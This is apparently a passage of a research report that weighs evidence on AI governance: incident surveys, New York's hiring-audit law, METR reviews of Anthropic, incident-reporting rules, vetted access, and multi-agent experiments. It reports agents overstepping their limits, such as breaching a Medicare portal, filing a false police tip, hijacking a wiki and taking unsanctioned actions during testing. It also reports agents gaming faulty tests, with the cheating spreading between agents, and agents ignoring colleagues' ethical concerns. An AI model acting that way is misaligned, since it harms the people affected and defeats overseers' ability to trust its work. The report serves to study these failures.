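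The compilation is also inconsistent about how governance relates to incidents. According to its text, companies with mature governance have 45% fewer security incidents and resolve breaches 70 days faster. In the table directly below, the 45% applies only to AI-related incidents, and the 70 days are attributed to AI monitoring tools rather than governance. The page also gives the AI security market's growth from $24.3 billion in 2024 to $133.8 billion in 2030 as 21.9% a year, but those figures imply about 33%.

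The claim then became more specific as it spread. Shadow AI Watch writes that the reduction "reflects a specific set of operational capabilities, not a policy document". The capabilities it lists are an inventory of AI systems, a dedicated team, monitoring by the security operations centre and the NIST framework for AI risk. These may be sensible, but Kumar's compilation doesn't connect them to the 45% figure. Until someone produces the original survey, the figure shouldn't count as evidence for either approach.

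The consultancy EY surveyed nearly 1,000 senior executives and found that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had 30% fewer risks than less prepared ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But that figure covers risks, not incidents. In the same survey, 99% of organisations reported some financial loss from AI risks, so companies with principles were probably about as likely to report a loss as those without.

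### Surveys that compare organisations by their controls

A few surveys include organisations with and without incidents and compare them by some kind of control.

The largest difference comes from Teleport (2026), a company that sells identity and access products. A research firm interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders for the company in December 2025. Of the organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task. This control restricts what AI systems can access, so the result is not evidence that a policy document or monitoring alone reduces incidents.

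Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 76%. Across the whole sample of 205 organisations, 59% reported an incident. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, that overall rate implies that about 60 had limited access, and about 10 of those reported an incident. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 29%, which is still far below 76%.

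The survey's wording is a bigger concern, because the 59% includes leaders who "strongly suspect" an incident, and leaders who think their AI has too much access are probably quicker to suspect one. An incident may also change how people describe their systems. A company whose agent deletes a database learns that the agent had permission to do so, while a company with the same permissions and no incident may still believe that access is tight. The data therefore don't establish the press release's claim that excessive privileges "drive" the higher incident rate.

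Such beliefs can differ greatly from what organisations do. The analyst firm EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum. The release doesn't compare incident rates between organisations that gave agents the minimum and those that didn't, which would have been a useful check on Teleport's result.

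Kroll, which sells cyber security services, commissioned a larger survey of 1,000 decision-makers in late 2025. Among organisations with very low security maturity, 89% had an incident involving AI in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Maturity covers a company's whole security programme, including detection and governance, so it's unclear from this result which part helped. Mature organisations were also more likely to run their AI through a central platform with security controls (69% compared with 39%). They presumably notice more of their incidents too, and if so the true difference in incident rates is larger than the reported one.

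Proofpoint's *2026 AI and Human Risk Landscape* (2026) points the other way. It covers more than 1,400 security professionals, and 63% of them said their organisation had AI security controls. Half of the organisations with controls still had a "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incident, according to TechInformed. State of AI, a website that summarises the survey, puts the share among all organisations at 42%. If both figures are right, only about 28% of organisations without controls reported an incident:

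(0.42 − 0.63 × 0.50) / 0.37 ≈ 0.28

Organisations that use AI heavily have more reason to install controls and more chances for something to go wrong, so a link between controls and incidents doesn't mean that controls cause incidents. Better monitoring and purchases made after an incident, both discussed earlier, would also contribute to this link. Proofpoint, which sells security products, presents the result as a sign that existing controls aren't good enough, which may also be true.

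The conflict with Teleport's findings may be partly due to the kinds of control involved. Installing a monitor often helps a company notice more incidents, which can raise the number it reports. Restricting an agent's access doesn't help anyone notice incidents, so it should not inflate that number. A survey that groups both as "controls" therefore combines a measure that lowers the recorded count with one that can raise it.

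Comparisons between industries have the same problem with exposure. Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, surveyed 900 technology leaders in the UK and US. Financial services firms had comparatively strong controls but the highest incident rate, 66% against 52% overall, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). These firms are also attractive targets, so testing whether the controls help would require comparing financial services firms that have them with those that don't.

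Other surveys group organisations by confidence, which is a poor proxy for having a control. In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident, compared with 33% of the rest. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, worked with Osterman Research to survey 750 people responsible for data, security or AI. Its report, *The State of AI 2026* (2026), describes confidence as a possible "risk indicator", but among its confident respondents, more confidence went with fewer incidents. Of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, 72% had an AI-related case of it, compared with 62% of the most confident.

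### How much depends on the question

The share of organisations that report an AI incident varies so much between surveys that differences in security can't be the main reason.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | Data governance software | Any security incident related to an AI agent, in a year | 88% |
| Kroll | Cyber security services | Security incident involving AI applications or models, in two years | 76% |
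| EMA, for Cequence | Protection for applications and agents | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Teleport | Identity and access products | AI-related security incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% |
| Gravitee, reported by DIGIT | AI agent management | Security or privacy incident related to an agent, in a year | 52% |
| Proofpoint, reported by State of AI | Cyber security products | Suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident | 42% |
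| IBM | Security products and consulting | Breach of an AI model or application, among breached organisations | 21% |

The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey described earlier found a rate of 8%, less than a tenth of AvePoint's. Even IBM's sample, which included only organisations that had suffered a breach, reported AI incidents less often than the general samples above it in the table.

The incident rate in EMA's survey more than doubles if it includes near misses. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 29% of organisations had measurable harm from an agent that exceeded its scope, while 35.6% caught the problem before any material harm. The headline's 65% combines both groups. This report counts only the first group as having had incidents and the second as near misses, which gives an incident rate of about 29%.

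Accuracy problems can inflate the count as well. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) reports that 55% of 252 technical decision-makers at business software companies had an AI-related incident within a year. The most common type, at 40%, was a hallucination (a false statement by a model) that caused a business error. Leaked or exposed data was reported by 17%, and a prompt injection or jailbreak by 14%. Between 17% and 31% had at least one of these two security problems, depending on how much the groups overlap.

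Organisations with and without safeguards can also be hard to compare because so few have none. In Georgian's data, only 6% of companies (about 15) had no guardrails, while 75% required human approval for some actions. Georgian says its data don't imply a causal link between guardrails and incidents.

Incident rates can differ even between surveys from the same organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two surveys in April 2026, five days apart. In *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), produced for Token Security, 65% did. If one survey had covered only companies with a certain control and the other only companies without it, the 18-point gap would have looked like a substantial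 effect of that control.

IBM's own surveys differ even more. In a separate survey of 2,000 technology executives, enterprises had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in 2025, about nine of them (17%) of high severity, according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. IBM adds that "in organizations with weak governance, more agents mean proportionally more incidents". If incidents grow in proportion to agents, the rate per agent stays the same, so this doesn't show that governance helps. IBM would have to show that well-governed organisations have a lower rate, or that their rate falls as they add agents.

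Questions about how quickly organisations can stop an AI system measure governance more directly, but the answers are just as sensitive to wording. ISACA (2026), a professional association, asked 681 auditors, security staff and similar professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. Of these, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour. In Gravitee's survey of technology leaders, only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The two surveys asked people in different jobs about different tasks. ISACA's release includes no incident rate, so it can't show whether organisations that can stop a system quickly have shorter or less harmful incidents. A survey could test this by asking the same organisations how long their last shutdown took, how many agents they run and how much damage each incident did.

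## Do audits, reporting duties and vetted access reduce harm?

Researchers have studied whether companies comply with audits, reporting duties and vetted access, but hardly anyone has measured whether these measures reduce harm. An audit or a reporting duty requires a company to show outsiders information such as test results or an account of what went wrong. Under *vetted access*, a developer offers a risky model only to organisations it has checked.

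### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few compulsory AI audit schemes with a record long enough to study. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law covers discrimination, not security, but it gives some idea of what happens when a government makes AI audits compulsory.

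The auditor compares how often the tool advances applicants from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio might lead an employer to fix or drop the tool, or give rejected applicants grounds to complain. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies.

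Few employers publish audit reports. Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted one, according to Legal Reader. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

This doesn't prove that most employers are breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is named for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt.

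Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them also makes the published results hard to trust. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 20 applicants who didn't give their sex. The true ratio would be 0.70 if all 20 were women and slightly above 1 if all 20 were men. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants with missing data.

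The city has done little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller audited the responsible department and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that violations were rare, because when auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff sent only three to the right place.

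The law seems to have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This reduces exposure to biased software, but a count of published audits wouldn't show it. It reduces discrimination only if the recruiters who took over are fairer than the software was.

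None of these studies measured discrimination itself. To measure it, researchers would need hiring rates by group, before and after July 2023, at employers in New York and at similar employers elsewhere.

### Outside reviews of AI developers

Outside reviews of the largest AI developers are mostly voluntary. The best-documented ones come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

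Reviewers could prevent harm by finding a weakness that the company then fixes, or by persuading the company to delay a model. Both require reviewers to see enough evidence and the company to act on what they find.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of the 2026 *Risk Report* covers harm from *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

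In terms of the earlier formula, the reviewers thought a catastrophic event was unlikely to start (a low h), not that Anthropic would reliably stop one (a high d × a). They therefore credited neither monitoring nor governance, and their conclusion could change with the next model. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, so someone who read only that report could not have learned this.

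Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff have since received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

Better access for reviewers has not meant that the public sees more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR on much of the argument.

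METR has disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the matching section of Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

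A revised report doesn't show that an incident was prevented. The clearest practical result so far is described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models that its own search had missed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that they would meet the independence rules for accountants.

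The objection that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because METR can only publish, and only while the arrangement lasts, whereas a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers. The objection about social ties is weaker, because METR has published criticism of Anthropic several times in 2026, but outsiders can't tell which criticisms it might have softened or left out.

### What companies must report, and when

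A reporting duty can reduce harm after an incident by letting victims protect themselves. It can also prevent later incidents, if other companies learn of a fault before it affects them or if the prospect of having to report makes a company more careful.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. But the EU has postponed its high-risk obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody will be able to compare incident rates before and after the obligations take effect for some years.

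California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
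- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York State's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and would have produced very few reports.

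Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a count of reports received under these rules. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, like those some other high-risk industries use to find hazards before anyone is hurt. Near misses are more common than disasters, so collecting them would give a regulator more to learn from in its first few years.

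### What late reports cost

Several incidents in 2026 became known long after they happened. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

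In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took about two months to detect and report this, which the police also called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a third case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and at times impersonated one of its administrators. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

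The delays meant that for about three months, Australian officials could not check what the agent had accessed, look for other weaknesses in the portal or warn anyone affected. There is no evidence that the delays caused much damage. For example, the police site had marked the false tip as spam.

Late reporting does more harm when the same fault can cause incidents elsewhere. Suppose a fault in a popular agent causes one incident a week, each at a different company, and a public warning would prevent half of them. If the developer issues the warning after 12 weeks instead of 2, there are 10 incidents in those 10 extra weeks instead of 5. In this invented example, the delay causes five incidents, none of them at the company where the first one happened, so the first victim's losses can be a poor guide to the harm from a late report.

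The new laws might not have helped in these cases. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder doesn't fit any of California's four categories, and a breach with minor effects probably doesn't either. Article 73 covers high-risk systems in the EU. A deadline is also of little use until the company has noticed the incident, and in Philadelphia part of the delay was in detection. Faster reporting there would have required better monitoring as well as a stricter law. (Many places also have older laws on reporting data breaches, which have a much longer record.)

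### Vetted access and general release

Anthropic has released similar models with restricted and public access. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and asked them to use it to secure their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

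Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, and vetting should reduce the share who want to. General release relies more on detection. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would try to misuse a model, and the public version's safeguards stop 99% of them. Suppose also that vetting cuts the share who would try to 1 in 100,000, but vetted users get a version without safeguards. Then 1 in 100,000 vetted users would make an unblocked attempt, compared with 1 in 1 million public users.

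| | Users | Would-be misusers | Successful misusers | Successful misusers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 |
| General release | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, vetted access leads to far less total misuse, even though each vetted user is ten times as likely to misuse the model successfully. The reduction comes mostly from having few users, so it would shrink as the developer let more organisations in. Small companies and hospitals outside the programme would also go without the model's help in fixing their software. A fair comparison of the two policies would count the attacks that wider access prevented as well as those it enabled.

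No public misuse rate exists for either model. Amodei has written that Anthropic has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to use its models for bioweapons, in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He also lists the delay of Mythos among the safety measures that cost the company money. This is evidence that some people try to misuse the models and that Anthropic gave up revenue to prevent it.

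Vetting users also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is about as well vetted as a user can be. It gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards used on models like Fable 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

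That is 21% of runs. The testers had asked the model to hack something, which most organisations don't do, so the figure doesn't represent the risk from vetted access in general. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests, which should do more to prevent a repeat than stricter vetting of the testers.

Exemptions for trusted people can also become very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify and hold responsible than anonymous customers, so they may have been less likely to misuse the models. But the exemption covered 133 million chats, which is a large number given that the main safeguard was that Anthropic knew who the contractors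 were.

### What 480 incidents reveal about accountability

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for evidence of nine duties or practices in 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. The duties and practices came from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's framework for AI risk. The study selected the incidents from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, leaving out malicious misuse, scams and copyright disputes. It used automated keyword searches, along with details such as how each incident came to light.

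| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report of a serious incident to authorities | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents where it applied |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Found in 57.5% |
| Data protection impact assessment | Found in 0.4% |
| Discovery through internal monitoring | 5.0%, or 24 incidents |

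Mumtaz and colleagues call the first two results non-compliance, but they don't mean a legal violation. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted its AI Act, and others happened outside the EU. A news article about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice is also unlikely to mention whether the company had done an impact assessment, so the 0.4% reflects what journalists write more than what companies do.

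At one point the paper also treats missing information as a missing safeguard. It describes continuous monitoring as absent in 90.6% of incidents because there was evidence of it in only 9.4%. The 90.6% apparently includes incidents for which the public record doesn't show whether monitoring was in place.

Of the 24 incidents that companies found through their own monitoring, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues say internal monitoring plausibly contributes directly to better compliance, and they recommend that organisations start with it.

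But much of this gap follows from how they measured compliance. One of their two signs that a company had monitoring was how it detected the incident, so finding an incident through internal monitoring itself counted towards compliance. The very low p-value doesn't remove this problem, because it only rules out chance.

A second comparison, based on NIST's framework, is less circular because it also covers how companies responded. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with monitoring may simply be better run, and that incidents companies find and fix quietly rarely reach the database.

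Like IBM's breach research, the study also has no comparison group without incidents, so it can't show whether following the rules prevents them.

### What companies do after an incident

Accountability should also make companies respond better when something goes wrong. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, with one news article per entry. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what anyone did in response, then sorted the responses into 32 types. In one entry about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and stopped running advertisements on more than 3.5 million videos.

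The model found a response in 6,902 entries (71%), and the final classification covers 6,893 of them. To check the extraction, Popchanovska and colleagues had a second model compare 375 sampled statements with the original articles, and it classified 86.7% as faithful. Most errors were dropped hedges, such as changing "the company may have" to "the company did".

The researchers started from an existing list of recommended safeguards, built from published frameworks, and added nine types of response that it lacked. These include switching off a feature, lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one of the nine added types. Much of what the public sees after an AI incident is therefore pressure from courts and regulators, compensation, or a company denying wrongdoing.

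Technical fixes may be undercounted, because companies seldom announce that they have retrained a model or changed an internal alarm, while a lawsuit is public from the start. The 29% of entries without a response are also ambiguous, because the study used only one article for each entry, often the first, and a company may have acted after it appeared.

Popchanovska and colleagues state that they recorded responses, not whether the responses worked or even took place. Starting from their data, researchers could compare incidents in which the company switched off the faulty feature with similar ones in which it only apologised, and count how many of each happened again within a year. They would have to match the incidents on severity, since companies are more likely to switch something off after a serious failure. They would also need to remove duplicates, because the same event can appear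 in all three databases.

### Paperwork, or slow effects?

Critics say that these mechanisms mostly produce documents. New York's law supports this criticism, since an employer could publish a bad score without changing anything.

Voluntary commitments are also weak because companies can rewrite them. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who complains that the third version of its safety policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that the old commitment was too rigid, but a rule the company can drop when inconvenient is unlikely to prevent much harm in the situations it was written for.

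Defenders reply that the effects are slow and poorly recorded, and they have a point. The audit data doesn't show which employers quietly dropped their hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old result. If researchers hadn't saved copies, the evidence of whether a tool had become fairer since 2023 would have been lost.

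Written reports can also reveal facts that a company could have kept private. Anthropic disclosed the 133 million unfiltered chats in its own risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several more admissions from it, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and has become less sceptical of such reports as a result. In both cases, though, the failure had already happened, so the report prevents harm only if it leads the company or a competitor to fix such failures sooner than they otherwise would have.

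Audits and reviews may take time to work, but that can't excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely. If New York's audits work slowly, impact ratios for the same tool at the same employer should improve from one year to the next, and faster than at employers outside the city. If the audits are only paperwork, the ratios will stay the same or the worst ones will no longer be public. METR and the companies could test outside reviews in a similar way by publishing how many weaknesses each review found, how many the company had fixed six months later, and whether any of the unfixed ones later caused an incident.

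## What have controlled experiments with groups of AI agents shown?

Researchers can require one simulated team of AI agents to appoint a safety owner and forbid another to do so, which they can rarely do with companies. They randomly assign each team's roles and rules, keep the model and task the same, and repeat the trial dozens of times. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens surveys of companies. Groups of agents also cause real incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counts three prominent recent cases that involved several agents, including the Hugging Face breach.

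### One agent compared with a team

A team of AI agents can behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics across 12 tasks. Some agents ignored emails in which other agents raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations.

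In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested why this happens and what might prevent it. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

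Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for at most 14. Even a perfect program would miss half of the cases if it stayed within budget. No program can meet both goals, so the agents have to decide which one to sacrifice.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught about 17 fewer cases among the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, compared with 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

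On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents (3 points). Teams of the other four models did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

### Which changes helped the teams

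Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table pools results from five Claude models and shows how much each change improved the safety score over the unmodified team. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
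| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Chance could explain the group chat's effect on the sepsis task and the safety lead's effect on the news task.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to edit any file, including other agents' work. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the task. The lead alone raised the sepsis detection rate by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made no difference with Opus 4.1. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably, and even then teams of Opus 4.6 agents stayed 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

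Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. In some teams another agent had to approve each coder's work, and in others the reviewers were also told to test the safety of the whole system, but neither kind of review closed the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either, nor did requiring coders to escalate concerns to the project manager. These results support giving one agent both the responsibility and the power to fix problems, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

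Independent checks were associated with safer results in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), where teams adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% of unchecked tasks and 34.9% of checked ones.

A higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program. A program that treated all 100 patients would score 100% on sepsis but cost four times the budget, so some of the gain from a safety lead may come from greater caution rather than better diagnosis. That caution may be right when a missed case is fatal, but a company would also want to know how much it costs.

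Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of AI agents write consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Another Claude model graded the proposals.

### How responsibility gets lost

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and tried to fix the problem. The model also recorded whether agents said the problem was another agent's job to fix or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation.

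Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the harm they found. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs with the same record of testing the program, finding harm and fixing it, the 24-point sepsis gap shrank to about 4 points. By this calculation, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

On the news task they account for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Agents in the unmodified teams discovered harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, and an instruction to report problems can't help much if agents don't look for them.

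The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the remedies, because the researchers randomly assigned a safety lead to some teams but couldn't randomly assign whether an agent noticed a problem. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how well each program had performed, which might have influenced its judgement.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents do after they see another agent break a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered each one, fixing its design and main analysis before running it. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

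Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty and could be passed only by returning a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

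Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those figures appear to come from teams whose live submissions filled the record, so agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would see more cheats and also cheat more. When Vaid wrote the records instead, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the same model. With gpt-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, and with gpt-5.6-terra it rose from 17% to 58%.

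The 44% is high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents with no teammates' work to copy cheated when given that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not given the sentence. An organisation can therefore encourage cheating by how it describes success, even while forbidding it.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But not all Anthropic models resist bad examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed models ten submissions from an agent that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4%.

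### What happens after a reviewer catches a cheat

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated.

It is unclear how much of the 34% comes from seeing the cheat. That rate is much higher than the 7% among agents working alone, but about the same as the 33% of team agents that cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work was in the record. Another experiment gives better evidence that a rejected cheat still spreads. Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalised. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, still well above 44%.

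In the simple model of detection earlier in this report, the chance of a harmful event, h, was fixed. Vaid's results suggest that h can rise when agents see other agents' attempts, even if a detector blocked those attempts. A higher h matters little if the detector checks everything. Suppose 1,000 agents submit code and 34% of them cheat. A reviewer as good as Vaid's that read every submission would let through about 2 of the 340 cheating submissions. If it read only a tenth of all submissions, more than 300 would get through, compared with about 63 if 7% of agents cheated.

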